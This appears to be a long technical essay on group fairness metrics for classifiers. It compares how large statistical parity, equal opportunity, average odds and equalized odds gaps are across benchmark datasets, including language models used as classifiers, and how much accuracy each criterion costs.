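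*Group Fairness Metrics*, a chapter of an online textbook, contains a good illustration, a logistic regression trained on synthetic hiring data. The widest gaps are between male and non-binary applicants, whose base rates work out at 0.23 and 0.14. Their FPRs are 0.055 and 0.023, a gap of only 0.033. Their TPRs are 0.81 and 0.64, a gap of 0.168. SPD is 0.118 and AOD 0.100, so equal opportunity has the largest gap by some distance. The base-rate term is 0.061 and would have to exceed 0.111 for statistical parity to overtake it. (The TPR for non-binary applicants rests on just 14 suitable people, so the figures are better as arithmetic than as evidence.)

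A very low base rate also keeps SPD small, because two small selection rates can't be far apart. Say only 3% of Group A and 1% of Group B are qualified. The lender keeps its TPRs of 0.60 and 0.50, and its FPRs fall to 0.008 and 0.002. Group A still has three times the base rate of Group B, but SPD is now 0.019, so the lender would pass statistical parity at a tolerance of 0.1 without any adjustment. EOD remains 0.10, and AOD is 0.053, about half of that.

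A common favourable outcome has the opposite effect. If 90% of borrowers repay, an accurate classifier approves nearly all of those who do, and both groups' TPRs approach 1. The TPR gap can't exceed the higher of the two groups' false negative rates, so EOD is small. The few people who won't repay are harder to identify, and their approval rates can differ widely between groups. The FPR gap therefore tends to be larger than the TPR gap, which makes AOD larger than EOD. Among the three standard datasets, the credit-default data are the natural place to look for this pattern, since most clients do not default.

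### Swapping the favourable label

Whether the favourable outcome is rare or common depends partly on how the analyst codes it. Suppose an analyst treats refusal as the positive class for the original lender. The new TPR is the share of unqualified people whom the lender refuses. This equals 1 minus the old FPR, which is 0.92 in Group A and 0.98 in Group B. The new FPR is the share of qualified people whom the lender refuses. This equals 1 minus the old TPR, which is 0.40 in Group A and 0.50 in Group B.

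Subtracting a rate from 1 reverses the direction of a gap but doesn't change its size. When the coding changes, the two error-rate gaps swap, so EOD falls from 0.10 to 0.06. AOD stays the same because it averages the same two sizes, and SPD stays the same because the refusal rates are as far apart as the selection rates were. In the identity, the first two terms swap values (0.048 and 0.020 in size) and the third remains 0.100.

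AOD is the mean of the two gap sizes, so it always lies between the EOD under one coding and the EOD under the other. Unless the two gaps are the same size, average odds has a larger gap than equal opportunity under one coding and a smaller gap under the other, for the same classifier and the same decisions. A paper that codes repayment as positive and a paper that codes default as positive can therefore reach opposite conclusions about which of these two criteria is harder to satisfy, without a calculation error in either.

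Brzezinski, Stachowiak and colleagues (2024), in *Properties of fairness measures in the context of varying class imbalance*, checked this symmetry by listing all 553,270,671 ways of filling in the two groups' confusion matrices for 56 people and calculating each fairness gap for every one. The distributions of the TPR gap and the FPR gap mirror each other as the positive class goes from rare to common. The distribution for statistical parity is the same whichever class is rare.

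Brzezinski and colleagues find that the TPR gap is exactly zero more often when positive labels are rare. This seems to conflict with the argument about floors, since it would make equal opportunity easier to satisfy. But at their most extreme setting, only two people have a positive label. With one in each group, each TPR can only be 0 or 1, so the gap must also be 0 or 1. They accept that such a small total may exaggerate how often perfect fairness occurs. They also count every possible table as equally likely, including those of classifiers that are nearly always wrong, so their frequencies don't indicate what gaps to expect from a classifier that someone would actually use.

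### The expected ranking

The predictions in the table follow from the base rates, the quality of the classifier and the coding of the label, and can be checked against measurements on real data. The first two rows assume that both error-rate gaps favour the same group, and that the TPR gap is the larger of the two when the favourable label is rare and the smaller when it is common. The second row also assumes that this group has the higher base rate, and "clearly different" there means that the base rates are enough percentage points apart for the base-rate term to pass the thresholds above. Base rates of 3% and 1% are usually too close.

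| Base rates | Classifier | Favourable label rare | Favourable label common |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equal | Useful but imperfect | EOD > AOD > SPD | AOD > SPD > EOD |
| Clearly different | Accurate, errors favour the group with the higher base rate | SPD > EOD > AOD | SPD > AOD > EOD |
| Clearly different | Accurate, errors favour the group with the lower base rate | SPD shrinks and can come last | SPD shrinks and can come last |
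| Different | Perfect | SPD equals the base-rate gap, EOD and AOD are zero | The same |
| Any | Ignores its inputs | All three are zero | All three are zero |

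## Measuring the gaps before any correction

The predicted ranking puts statistical parity first when base rates clearly differ and the errors favour the group with the higher base rate. In April 2026, Li and colleagues measured all three gaps in ordinary classifiers before comparing ways of correcting them, which makes their study a good test of this prediction. They used three datasets with two protected attributes each, giving six tasks.

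For every task they trained four conventional kinds of model: logistic regression, a random forest (many decision trees that vote), a support vector machine (which separates the two classes by the widest margin) and a neural network with five hidden layers. They dropped records with missing values, trained on a random 80% of the rest and tested on the remaining 20%, then repeated this with two more random splits. Each figure below is an average over the resulting 12 classifiers. The test sets keep the natural mix of groups and labels, and AOD is the absolute version.

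| Task | Accuracy | SPD | EOD | AOD | FPR gap (recovered) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adult, sex | 0.849 | 0.181 | 0.096 | 0.086 | 0.076 |
| Adult, race | 0.849 | 0.098 | 0.077 | 0.057 | 0.037 |
| COMPAS, sex | 0.646 | 0.284 | 0.221 | 0.259 | 0.297 |
| COMPAS, race | 0.646 | 0.287 | 0.236 | 0.257 | 0.278 |
| Credit, sex | 0.813 | 0.021 | 0.011 | 0.018 | 0.025 |
| Credit, age | 0.813 | 0.053 | 0.030 | 0.047 | 0.064 |

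SPD is the largest of the three measures in all six tasks. AOD is the smallest on Adult and in the middle on COMPAS and the credit data. SPD leads by a wide margin only on Adult with sex as the protected attribute, where SPD is almost twice the next largest gap. On the credit data with sex, SPD exceeds AOD by 0.003, which is too small a difference to support a conclusion from three splits.

The study does not report the FPR gaps in the last column, but they can be calculated from its results as 2 × AOD − EOD. For Adult with sex, the gap is 2 × 0.086 − 0.096 = 0.076. The formula also holds for averages over 12 classifiers, and rounding changes the result by at most about 0.0015.

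In three tasks (COMPAS with sex and both credit tasks), the recovered FPR gap is larger than SPD. A tester who scored equalized odds by the larger of its two gaps, as Fairlearn does by default, would therefore find it harder to satisfy than statistical parity in at least half of the tasks. With the same classifiers, the common expectation holds reasonably well for equalized odds but fails in every task for average odds.

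### Why Adult and COMPAS disagree

Li and colleagues also report accuracy and the average of the TPR and the true negative rate (TNR). From these two figures and the base rate, we can calculate the TPR and TNR for the dataset as a whole.

| Dataset | Share with the favourable label | Overall TPR | Overall FPR |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adult | about 0.25 | 0.61 | 0.07 |
| COMPAS | about 0.55 | 0.69 | 0.41 |
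| Credit | about 0.78 | 0.96 | 0.70 |

On Adult, the classifiers wrongly predict a high income for only about 7% of low earners. A rate this close to zero limits the FPR gap between groups, which brings AOD below EOD. On the credit data, the classifiers approve about 96% of the clients who go on to pay. This rate is close to 100%, which limits the TPR gap instead, and the FPR gap is more than twice as large as the TPR gap for both sex and age.

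On COMPAS, neither rate is near 0 or 1, and both gaps are wide, at 0.297 for the FPR and 0.221 for the TPR. The TPR is somewhat closer to 1 than the FPR is to 0, which is consistent with the TPR gap being smaller but only weakly explains the difference.

It is clearer that the disagreement between the datasets depends on how the label is coded. If low income were the positive class on Adult, EOD would be 0.076 for sex and 0.037 for race, and AOD would be the middle of the three gaps, as on COMPAS. If rearrest were the positive class on COMPAS, EOD would be 0.297 for sex and 0.278 for race, and AOD would be the smallest gap, as on Adult. Recoding either dataset alone would make the two agree on which gap is smallest. Recoding COMPAS would also make EOD the largest gap for sex, ahead of SPD at 0.284.

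Jiang and Dobriban (2025), in *Fair Classification by Direct Intervention on Operating Characteristics*, trained a small neural network on 5,278 Black and white defendants from COMPAS, with reoffending as the positive class, and averaged the results over 50 random seeds. Before any correction, the selection-rate gap was 0.28, the TPR gap (EOD) was 0.27 and the FPR gap was 0.19. AOD was therefore 0.23, the smallest of the three measures. If the favourable label is the positive class instead, EOD falls to 0.19 and AOD is in the middle, which is the order Li and colleagues found.

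Statistical parity also comes first for different reasons on the two datasets. *Balancing Fairness, Privacy, and Accuracy* (2026), a paper on training models under several constraints at once, gives the base-rate gap between men and women as 0.1945 on Adult and 0.1407 on COMPAS. The part of SPD that comes from base rates is roughly this gap times the difference between the overall TPR and FPR:

- Adult: 0.1945 × 0.54 ≈ 0.10, out of an SPD of 0.181
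- COMPAS: 0.1407 × 0.28 ≈ 0.04, out of an SPD of 0.284

On Adult, more than half of SPD would remain even if the classifier treated men and women with the same true label alike. On COMPAS, about a seventh would remain, because the classifiers predict rearrest poorly. On both datasets, SPD exceeds AOD only because of its base-rate part. Without that part, SPD would drop to about 0.08 on Adult and 0.24 on COMPAS.

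### How many tasks pass

A tester who only needs a pass or a fail might not notice any of this. The table counts the tasks in which each gap is within the tolerance. The last column counts those in which both the TPR gap and the FPR gap are within it, which is the strict reading of equalized odds.

| Tolerance | SPD | EOD | AOD | TPR and FPR gaps both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 3 of 6 | 4 of 6 | 4 of 6 | 4 of 6 |
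| 0.05 | 1 of 6 | 2 of 6 | 2 of 6 | 1 of 6 |
| 0.02 | 0 of 6 | 1 of 6 | 1 of 6 | 0 of 6 |

Equal opportunity and average odds pass the same tasks at every tolerance, and statistical parity passes one fewer. Strict equalized odds passes as many tasks as equal opportunity at 0.1, but only as many as statistical parity at the two tighter tolerances, because the FPR gaps on the credit data (0.064 and 0.025) are just too large.

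Some of these results are very close to the tolerance. Adult with race passes statistical parity at a tolerance of 0.1 with a gap of 0.098, and credit with sex fails it at 0.02 with a gap of 0.021. On COMPAS, every gap is more than twice the loosest tolerance, so all the criteria are hard to satisfy and their ranking hardly matters.

### More datasets and more splits

*FairRF* includes uncorrected baselines that can serve as a second check. Its researchers tuned each conventional model, then repeated every experiment on 20 random splits, which gives a standard deviation for every gap. They added three datasets: a Portuguese bank's marketing campaign (used to predict whether a customer will subscribe to a deposit), German credit (whether an applicant is a good risk) and MEPS, a US survey of how much medical care people use. The logistic regression results were as follows.

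| Task | SPD | EOD | AOD |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adult, sex | 0.188 | 0.122 | 0.102 |
| Adult, race | 0.099 | 0.082 | 0.060 |
| COMPAS, sex | 0.265 | 0.178 | 0.237 |
| COMPAS, race | 0.182 | 0.109 | 0.159 |
| Bank, age | 0.201 | 0.181 | 0.142 |
| German credit, sex | 0.102 | 0.066 | 0.082 |
| German credit, age | 0.202 | 0.159 | 0.152 |
| MEPS, race | 0.113 | 0.176 | 0.111 |

The paper also reports results for random forests and support vector machines on the same eight tasks, which makes 24 combinations of model and task. SPD is largest in 21 of them, EOD in three and AOD in none. The paper's formula for AOD is the signed mean, so a few of the AOD figures may be a little low.

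EOD and AOD are each the smallest gap in 12 combinations, and which one is smallest depends largely on how common the favourable label is. On Adult, Bank and MEPS, where the favourable label is rare, AOD is smallest in 11 of 12 combinations. On COMPAS and German credit, where it is the more common label, EOD is smallest in 11 of 12. This pattern strongly supports the floor-and-ceiling argument. The differences in the two exceptions are small. A random forest on Adult with sex has an EOD of 0.080 and an AOD of 0.085, with standard deviations of 0.022 and 0.011. Logistic regression on German credit with age has an EOD of 0.159 and an AOD of 0.152, with standard deviations around 0.08 because the dataset has only 1,000 people.

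Equal opportunity has the largest gap in three cases, two of them on MEPS. With logistic regression on MEPS, EOD is 0.176 (standard deviation 0.030) and SPD is 0.113 (standard deviation 0.008), so sampling variation doesn't explain why EOD is larger.

Strict equalized odds again gives a different result from average odds. The FPR gap must be at least 2 × AOD − EOD, even if AOD is computed from signed gaps. With the FPR gap set to that minimum, the larger of the two error-rate gaps exceeds SPD in at least 10 of the 24 combinations, half of them on COMPAS.

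The choice of model also affects the gaps, but not consistently. On Adult with sex, SPD barely changes between the three kinds of model (0.185 to 0.191), while EOD ranges from 0.080 for the random forest to 0.149 for the support vector machine. On COMPAS with sex, by contrast, SPD ranges from 0.170 to 0.279. The averages that Li and colleagues report over four models do not show differences like these. Their SPD of 0.287 for COMPAS with race is also well above all three *FairRF* baselines (0.150 to 0.226). The order of the gaps seems much more consistent between studies than their sizes.

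### Newer census data

Researchers have since built replacements for Adult from the American Community Survey, a large yearly survey by the US Census Bureau. *Training Fair Tabular Foundation Models* used the 2018 survey to create 120 tasks by combining five prediction problems, three protected attributes (sex, age and race) and eight states. Four of the six uncorrected models in the comparison are conventional. The other two, TabICLv2 and TabPFNv2.5, are tabular foundation models, which are trained in advance on a huge number of tables and can then make predictions for a new table without further training.

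| Model | Accuracy | SPD | TPR gap | Larger of the TPR and FPR gaps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nearest neighbours | 0.716 | 0.106 | 0.093 | 0.139 |
| Logistic regression | 0.728 | 0.107 | 0.094 | 0.134 |
| XGBoost (boosted trees) | 0.744 | 0.116 | 0.097 | 0.144 |
| Random forest | 0.745 | 0.113 | 0.100 | 0.147 |
| TabPFNv2.5 | 0.770 | 0.121 | 0.098 | 0.145 |
| TabICLv2 | 0.771 | 0.120 | 0.096 | 0.140 |

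For all six models, equalized odds, scored by its larger gap, is furthest from being satisfied, followed by statistical parity and then equal opportunity. This is the best evidence so far that the two-rate criterion is hardest to satisfy, and it comes from far more tasks than the three classic datasets provide.

This doesn't show where average odds ranks. The average odds difference (AOD) is at least half the larger of the TPR and FPR gaps, and at most the mean of that larger gap and the TPR gap. For these models, AOD is therefore between about 0.07 and 0.12, so it could be larger or smaller than the equal opportunity gap and, for most of the models, the statistical parity gap as well.

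SPD also tends to rise with accuracy in this table. It is 14% higher for TabPFNv2.5 than for nearest neighbours, while the TPR gap is about 5% higher. We would expect this if better classifiers reproduce more of the difference in base rates, although six averages can't rule out other explanations.

On 12 other tasks from older datasets, including Adult, COMPAS and German credit, the same models had smaller gaps, and the order of the gaps was less consistent. The TPR gap was still the smallest for all six models. The larger error-rate gap exceeded SPD for four of them and was slightly below it for XGBoost and TabICLv2.

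In the census tasks, "favourable" doesn't always mean much. One of the five tasks is predicting whether a person's commute takes more than 20 minutes, and it is hard to see why anyone would want that prediction. When neither outcome is better, the choice between the TPR gap and the FPR gap is arbitrary, and so is the ranking of equal opportunity against average odds.

The income task is easier to interpret. Jiang and Dobriban ran it on 1,664,500 people in five racial groups. Before correction, the widest gaps between any two groups were 0.25 in selection rates, 0.24 in TPRs and 0.09 in FPRs. The TPR and FPR gaps average 0.165, so the order is the same as on Adult, with the statistical parity gap slightly larger than the equal opportunity gap and the average odds gap clearly the smallest. Kenfack, Ebrahimi Kahou and Aïvodji (2025), in *Towards Fair In-Context Learning with Tabular Foundation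 Models*, tested an earlier version of TabPFN on Adult itself. Its SPD was 0.170 and its EOD 0.088, close to what Li and colleagues measured for sex with conventional models, so a new kind of model doesn't by itself change the ranking.

### Language models as classifiers

Li and colleagues tested language models as classifiers. They wrote out each person's record as a list of features and values, added a description of the task and asked the model for a prediction. This section uses their results from prompts without worked examples, where the model had to rely on what it already associated with the features. They tested GPT-4o-mini on all six tasks and four stronger models on Adult only. All five models predate the current ones, so the figures show what can happen when a language model makes such decisions, but newer models might behave differently.

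| Model | Adult, sex: SPD / EOD / AOD | Adult, race: SPD / EOD / AOD |
|---|---|---|
| Conventional models | 0.181 / 0.096 / 0.086 | 0.098 / 0.077 / 0.057 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 0.262 / 0.179 / 0.169 | 0.213 / 0.161 / 0.159 |
| GPT-5 | 0.262 / 0.316 / 0.227 | 0.163 / 0.219 / 0.153 |
| Qwen3-Max-Thinking | 0.250 / 0.289 / 0.210 | 0.149 / 0.165 / 0.124 |
| DeepSeek-v3.2 | 0.445 / 0.492 / 0.414 | 0.305 / 0.336 / 0.287 |
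| Gemini-2.5-Flash | 0.290 / 0.142 / 0.166 | 0.193 / 0.098 / 0.119 |

For GPT-5, Qwen3-Max-Thinking and DeepSeek-v3.2, equal opportunity has the largest gap for both sex and race. GPT-5 is almost as accurate as the conventional models on this task (0.833 against 0.849), but its TPR gap between men and women is more than three times as wide. Because about a quarter of the people are high earners, the extra 0.22 in the TPR gap adds only about 0.055 to SPD. A tester who looked only at selection rates would see that GPT-5 was worse than a conventional model but would badly underestimate the difference for high earners.

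Gemini-2.5-Flash has the opposite order, with SPD the largest gap and EOD the smallest. Floors don't explain the difference, because Gemini-2.5-Flash and DeepSeek-v3.2 both wrongly predict a high income for roughly a quarter of low earners, yet their EODs for sex are 0.142 and 0.492 respectively. Kenfack and colleagues list an older language model, LLaMA-2-13B, with an SPD of 0.14 and an EOD of 0.11 on Adult, so EOD isn't always the largest gap for language models either.

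GPT-4o-mini produced the most extreme result on COMPAS with race, with an SPD of 0.608, an EOD of 0.778 and an AOD of 0.623. The conventional models had an EOD of 0.236 at almost the same accuracy (0.646, against 0.643 for GPT-4o-mini). On COMPAS with sex, GPT-4o-mini had smaller gaps than the conventional models, with an SPD of 0.236, an EOD of 0.149 and an AOD of 0.182.

The equal opportunity difference (EOD) is the largest gap in nine of the 14 combinations of language model and task, and the statistical parity difference (SPD) is the largest in the other five. At a tolerance of 0.1, statistical parity and equal opportunity are each satisfied in two combinations and average odds in one. By that count average odds is the hardest criterion to satisfy, but only by one combination.

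On the credit data, with sex as the protected attribute, the study reports an SPD of 0.087, an EOD of 0.194 and an AOD of 0.124 for GPT-4o-mini, which implies an FPR gap of 0.054. These numbers don't fit the study's coding, in which paying on time is the positive class. About 78% of clients pay on time, so the TPR gap alone should contribute 0.78 × 0.194 = 0.151 to SPD, and the FPR gap could cancel no more than 0.012 of that. The base-rate term can't explain the remaining difference from the reported SPD, because the model barely distinguishes payers from defaulters.

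With default as the positive class, the weights swap and the sum is 0.22 × 0.194 + 0.78 × 0.054 = 0.085, close to the published SPD. The most likely explanation is that someone reversed the label coding for this result. If so, the EOD consistent with the rest of the study is 0.054, while SPD and AOD stay at 0.087 and 0.124. Average odds would then have the largest gap of the three, which happens nowhere else in the study's published uncorrected results.

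## Pricing each criterion in lost accuracy

In most of the measurements so far, statistical parity starts with the largest gap. But the usual argument that average odds is hardest to satisfy is that equalized odds leaves a developer less room to keep the classifier accurate. Counting the equations each criterion imposes supports this argument, at least when the gaps must be exactly zero.

Most classifiers give each person a score and select everyone whose score is above a cut-off. With two groups, the developer sets two cut-offs, one for each group. Statistical parity requires equal selection rates and equal opportunity requires equal TPRs, so each criterion imposes one equation on the cut-offs. Under either one, choosing Group A's cut-off determines Group B's, and the developer can still pick the pair that makes the fewest mistakes. Equalized odds imposes two equations, one for the TPRs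 and one for the FPRs, which usually leaves the developer no freedom to adjust the cut-offs to reduce mistakes.

More groups make this worse. With four racial groups, there are four cut-offs to set. Statistical parity and equal opportunity each impose three equations on them, which leaves one cut-off free. Equalized odds imposes six equations, so in general no set of four cut-offs satisfies it.

The number of equations that average odds imposes depends on the formula. Setting the mean of the absolute gaps to zero imposes two, as equalized odds does, because the TPR gap and the FPR gap must both be zero. Setting the signed mean to zero imposes only one, TPR gap + FPR gap = 0, so it leaves as much freedom as statistical parity does.

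### Finding a point that both groups can reach

A receiver operating characteristic (ROC) curve plots a score's TPR against its FPR for every possible cut-off. The strictest cut-off selects nobody and sits in the bottom left corner. Lowering the cut-off moves the point up and to the right until the classifier selects everybody. A more informative score gives a curve that bulges further towards the top left. Each group has its own curve, because the same score can predict repayment better in one group than in another.

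On this plot, equal opportunity requires both groups to be at the same height, which is always possible if the curves are continuous. Equalized odds requires them to be at the same point, so their curves have to meet there. Hardt and colleagues point out that the curves may meet only in the two corners, where the classifier gives everyone the same answer, and that a crossing elsewhere may give a poor trade-off between the two kinds of error. If two groups' scores differ only by a fixed shift among people with the same true label, the curves coincide, and separate cut-offs that undo the shift satisfy equalized odds exactly.

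In other cases their solution makes some decisions at random. The lender sets two cut-offs for a group, accepts everyone above the higher one, refuses everyone below the lower one, and accepts people in between with a fixed probability. On average, this puts the group on the straight line between two points of its curve. A group that the score predicts well can therefore move down from its own curve to a point that the other group can reach. The best equalized odds classifier lies on the lower of the two boundaries, so at any given FPR both groups get the TPR of whichever group the score predicts less well there.

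The construction also works for a lender who has yes/no decisions but no scores. Group A starts at an FPR of 0.08 and a TPR of 0.60, and Group B at 0.02 and 0.50. Randomly refusing some of Group A's selected applicants moves that group straight towards the bottom left corner, and randomly accepting some of Group B's refused applicants moves that group straight towards the top right. The two lines meet at an FPR of 0.070 and a TPR of 0.526. To reach that point, the lender refuses 12.4% of the 236 people originally selected in Group A and accepts 5.1% of the 932 originally refused in Group B. The expected number of errors rises from 244 to 302, and no other shared point gives fewer.

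The same search for the cheapest random changes gives a price for each criterion. The table counts the extra errors among the 2,000 applicants.

| Criterion | Equations | Gap exactly zero | Gap at most 0.05 | Gap at most 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equal opportunity | 1 | 21 | 10 | 0 |
| Average odds, signed mean | 1 | 29 | 11 | 0 |
| Average odds, absolute mean | 2 | 58 | 11 | 0 |
| Equalized odds, both gaps | 2 | 58 | 13 | 0 |
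| Statistical parity | 1 | 88 | 62 | 36 |

When the gap must be exactly zero, equalized odds loses nearly three times as much accuracy as equal opportunity and twice as much as the signed mean, as its two equations would suggest. The classifier that brings the signed mean to zero still has TPR and FPR gaps of 0.041, in opposite directions. At a tolerance of 0.05, however, absolute average odds requires only one more error than equal opportunity. The second equation reduces accuracy mainly as the gap nears zero, and few testers insist on a gap that small. Statistical parity loses the most accuracy in every column, even though it imposes only one equation, because it has the largest gap to close.

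These accuracy losses are on the high side, since a lender with scores would reject its weakest applicants first instead of choosing at random. Tang and Zhang (2022), in *Attainability and Optimality*, prove a general version of this for equalized odds: training with the constraint, using all the features, does at least as well as correcting finished yes/no decisions. Hardt and colleagues show, however, that correction loses nothing by comparison if it starts from an ideal score, which is the true probability that a person is qualified, given everything the lender knows.

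Random decisions can give two applicants with identical files different answers, which Tang and Zhang see as a concern when the stakes are high. They also warn that people may turn the random output back into fixed decisions, which would generally break equalized odds again. Pinzón, Palamidessi and colleagues (2021), in *On the impossibility of non-trivial accuracy under fairness constraints*, are more sympathetic to randomness, arguing that chance is sometimes the only fair way to hand out something scarce that can't be divided.

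### The most accurate classifier under each criterion

*Bayes-Optimal Fair Classification with Linear Disparity Constraints via Pre-, In-, and Post-processing* (Zeng, Cheng and Dobriban, 2024) derives the rule that makes the fewest errors while keeping a fairness gap within a chosen tolerance. Let η be the probability that an applicant is qualified, given the applicant's features and group. Accepting the applicant is correct with probability η and refusing is correct with probability 1 − η, so accepting rather than refusing adds 2η − 1 to the expected number of correct decisions. With no fairness constraint, the best rule accepts whenever 2η − 1 is above zero, or equivalently, whenever η is above one half.

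A fairness constraint replaces the zero with a charge. Accepting someone from the favoured group has to be worth more than the charge, and for the other group the charge is negative, so it works as a credit. The rule accepts when

- statistical parity: 2η − 1 > s × t / p
- equal opportunity: 2η − 1 > s × t × η / q
- equalized odds: 2η − 1 > s × t₁ × η / q + s × t₂ × (1 − η) / u

Here s is +1 for Group A and −1 for Group B. Among all applicants, p is the share who belong to the person's group, q is the share who belong to it and are qualified, and u is the share who belong to it and are unqualified. The multiplier t is the weight given to the gap relative to accuracy. It is zero if the unconstrained rule already meets the tolerance, and otherwise the value closest to zero that makes the rule meet it. Equalized odds needs two multipliers, t₁ for the TPR gap and t₂ for the FPR gap.

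The charges differ because an acceptance affects the three rates differently. Any acceptance raises the group's selection rate by the same amount. Only the acceptance of a qualified person raises its TPR, so the expected effect, and with it the charge, grows with η. Solving each line for η turns it into a cut-off for each group:

| Criterion | Accept when η is above |
|---|---|
| Statistical parity | 1/2 + s t / (2p) |
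| Equal opportunity | q / (2q − s t) |
| Equalized odds | (q u + s t₂ q) / (2 q u + s (t₂ q − t₁ u)) |

(In the corollary where Zeng and colleagues list the common cases, the parity formula lacks the 2 in front of p, but the theorem behind it includes the 2.)

The lender's two groups are the same size, so p is 0.5 for both, and setting t = 0.1 for statistical parity moves the cut-offs equally far, to 0.60 for Group A and 0.40 for Group B. For equal opportunity, q is 0.15 in Group A and 0.05 in Group B, and setting t = 0.02 gives cut-offs of 0.54 and 0.42. Group B's cut-off moves further because the group has fewer qualified members, so accepting each one raises its TPR more.

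Zeng and colleagues state that the equalized odds formula needs only one cut-off per group for any tolerance above zero. This seems too strong when the ROC curves are further apart than the tolerance. The better-predicted group must then operate at a point below its own ROC curve, as in Hardt and colleagues' construction, and no single cut-off on η can reach that point. The two multipliers take values that make both sides of the inequality equal for every member of that group, so the inequality no longer determines whom to accept.

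Zeng and colleagues also prove that the accuracy lost by shrinking a gap in selection rates, TPRs or FPRs is convex, so each further reduction lowers accuracy by at least as much as the previous one of the same size. The lender's absolute average odds follow the same pattern. Reducing them from 0.08 to 0.05 adds 11 errors, and reducing them from 0.05 to zero adds another 47.

### When the predictions are perfect

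A lender with perfect predictions would satisfy equal opportunity, equalized odds and average odds without losing any accuracy. To satisfy statistical parity, it would have to select equal numbers from its two equal-sized groups instead of 300 from Group A and 100 from Group B. Each wrong decision changes one group's count by one, so closing the difference of 200 takes at least 200 errors among the 2,000 applicants and lowers accuracy from 100% to at most 90%. The lender could refuse 200 people in Group A who would repay, accept 200 in Group B who wouldn't, or do some of each. Allowing the groups' selection rates to differ by 0.1 would still require at least 100 errors.

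When groups differ in size, the minimum number of errors under statistical parity is the base-rate gap times the size of the smaller group. The criterion therefore lowers overall accuracy only slightly when one group is a small minority, but the proportion of that group who receive a wrong decision is the same whatever the group's size.

### The credit-score case

Hardt and colleagues compared the losses from all the criteria on the same real data, which few studies do. They used 301,536 credit scores from 2003, on a scale from 300 to 850, for Asian, Black, Hispanic and white people. A person counted as a defaulter if they failed to pay a debt for at least 90 days on any account in the following 18 to 24 months. They assumed a lender that makes money on applicants with more than an 82% chance of not defaulting, so lending to a defaulter costs it about 4.6 times as much as turning away a good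 borrower.

The benchmark is the profit from choosing the most profitable cut-off for each racial group separately.

| Rule | Share of maximum profit kept |
|---|---|
| One cut-off for everyone | 99.3% |
| Equal opportunity | 92.8% |
| Equalized odds | 80.2% |
| Statistical parity | 69.8% |

Equalized odds reduces accuracy by well over twice as much as equal opportunity, as expected, but statistical parity reduces it by half as much again as equalized odds. The order matches the first column of the lender's price table. Holding absolute average odds at exactly zero would lose as much accuracy as equalized odds. Allowing a tolerance would reduce the loss, but Hardt and colleagues don't report by how much.

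The scores predict default most accurately for white applicants. Equal opportunity lets the lender use that extra accuracy to avoid bad loans. Equalized odds doesn't, because using it would make loans harder to get for white defaulters than for defaulters in other groups. The lender instead has to treat everyone as if the scores were only as informative as they are for the worst-predicted group, which requires some random decisions. It also lends more cautiously, so loans become slightly harder to get for good borrowers of every race.

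The gap between equal opportunity and equalized odds depends partly on the outcome Hardt and colleagues chose. At the common cut-off of 620, the chance of default on any account is 18%, but the chance of default on a particular new loan is only about 2%. They used the first figure because a higher default rate better illustrates the difference between their two criteria. Using the second would change the percentages but may well leave the order the same.

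### When equal opportunity leaves no useful accuracy

When the features leave a lot of doubt about who is qualified, even the criterion that loses the least accuracy in that case can make a classifier no more accurate than giving everyone the same answer. Pinzón and colleagues give a small example with two groups, C and D, and a single yes/no feature.

| Applicants | Share of everyone | Chance of being qualified |
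|---|---|---|
| Group C, feature absent | 3/8 | 45% |
| Group C, feature present | 1/8 | 75% |
| Group D, feature absent | 2/8 | 75% |
| Group D, feature present | 2/8 | 80% |

The most accurate classifier refuses the applicants with a 45% chance and accepts everyone else, and it is right 68.75% of the time. Its TPR is 0.36 in Group C and 1 in Group D. It can close that gap by accepting more of the applicants at 45%, which loses 0.1 correct decisions per applicant on average, or by refusing applicants in Group D, which loses at least 0.5 per applicant. Accepting all the applicants at 45% closes the gap with the smallest loss. Everyone is then accepted, which requires no information from the applications, and accuracy falls to 65%.

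Pinzón and colleagues prove that such cases exist for any set of features with at least two possible values, but they don't estimate how common these cases are. Working through the same numbers for statistical parity and equalized odds also leads to accepting everyone, with the same 65% accuracy, so the example isn't evidence that equal opportunity is especially hard to satisfy.

Tang and Zhang prove that random decisions can turn any non-trivial classifier into a non-trivial one that satisfies equalized odds. This doesn't contradict the previous result, because "non-trivial" means something different in each. Tang and Zhang only require the decisions to carry some information about who is qualified, and a classifier can do that and still make more mistakes than one that accepts everybody.

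### Fairness among equally accurate models

The loss of accuracy seems to be much smaller on many real datasets. Developers can usually find many models with almost the same accuracy, called the Rashomon set, and some of these are much fairer than others. In *Be Intentional About Fairness!*, Dai, Ravishankar and colleagues (2025) looked for the fairest ones. They estimated each person's probability of a positive label, started from the most accurate predictions, and then flipped predictions where doing so reduced the gap most for the least expected loss of accuracy.

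Removing the whole statistical parity gap lowered accuracy by less than half a percentage point on the German credit data and on a set of 184,308 US health records, and by slightly more than two points on Adult. Adult also has by far the widest base-rate gap of the three datasets, about 0.20 between men and women, compared with 0.08 on the credit data and 0.09 on the health data.

The rule for perfect predictions implies that a flawless classifier would lose more than six percentage points of accuracy by satisfying statistical parity on Adult, since women are about a third of the people in the data. An ordinary classifier loses about a third as much because it is unsure about many people, and flipping a prediction with a probability near 50% barely lowers accuracy.

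Dai and colleagues report very similar results for the TPR gap and the FPR gap. They closed only one gap at a time, so their experiments don't measure how much accuracy is lost under equalized odds, the comparison one would most want.

A model picked at random from the set is much less fair than the fairest one, so developers have to search for a fair model. The search also has a drawback that accuracy doesn't measure. On the German credit data, the model that eliminates the parity gap changes the prediction for 11.6% of women and 3.3% of men.

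These accuracy losses are best treated as a lower limit, for two reasons. Dai and colleagues allowed any combination of yes/no answers, including many that no ordinary training method would produce. They also used the protected attribute to choose which answers to flip, and legal scholars disagree about how far US law permits that.

### Estimating the best achievable trade-off

Developers who measure a loss of accuracy can't easily tell whether the fairness criterion or a poor mitigation method caused it. *Practical Estimation of the Bayes Optimal Fairness-Accuracy Tradeoff with Soft Labels* (Sharma, Koç and colleagues, 2026) addresses this with a method for estimating the lowest error any classifier could achieve for each size of fairness gap. The method uses only each person's group and a soft label, the probability that the person's true label is positive, so it doesn't need features or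 a trained fair classifier.

The method uses the parity and equal opportunity cut-offs from Zeng and colleagues. For each value of the trade-off parameter t, it computes the cut-offs from the group shares in one half of the data and estimates the error and the gap on the other half. Accepting a person with a soft label of 0.7 adds 0.3 expected errors, and rejecting them adds 0.7. A group's TPR is the sum of the soft labels of its accepted members divided by the sum for the whole group. A search over t then traces the curve of error against the gap, from the unconstrained classifier to a gap of zero.

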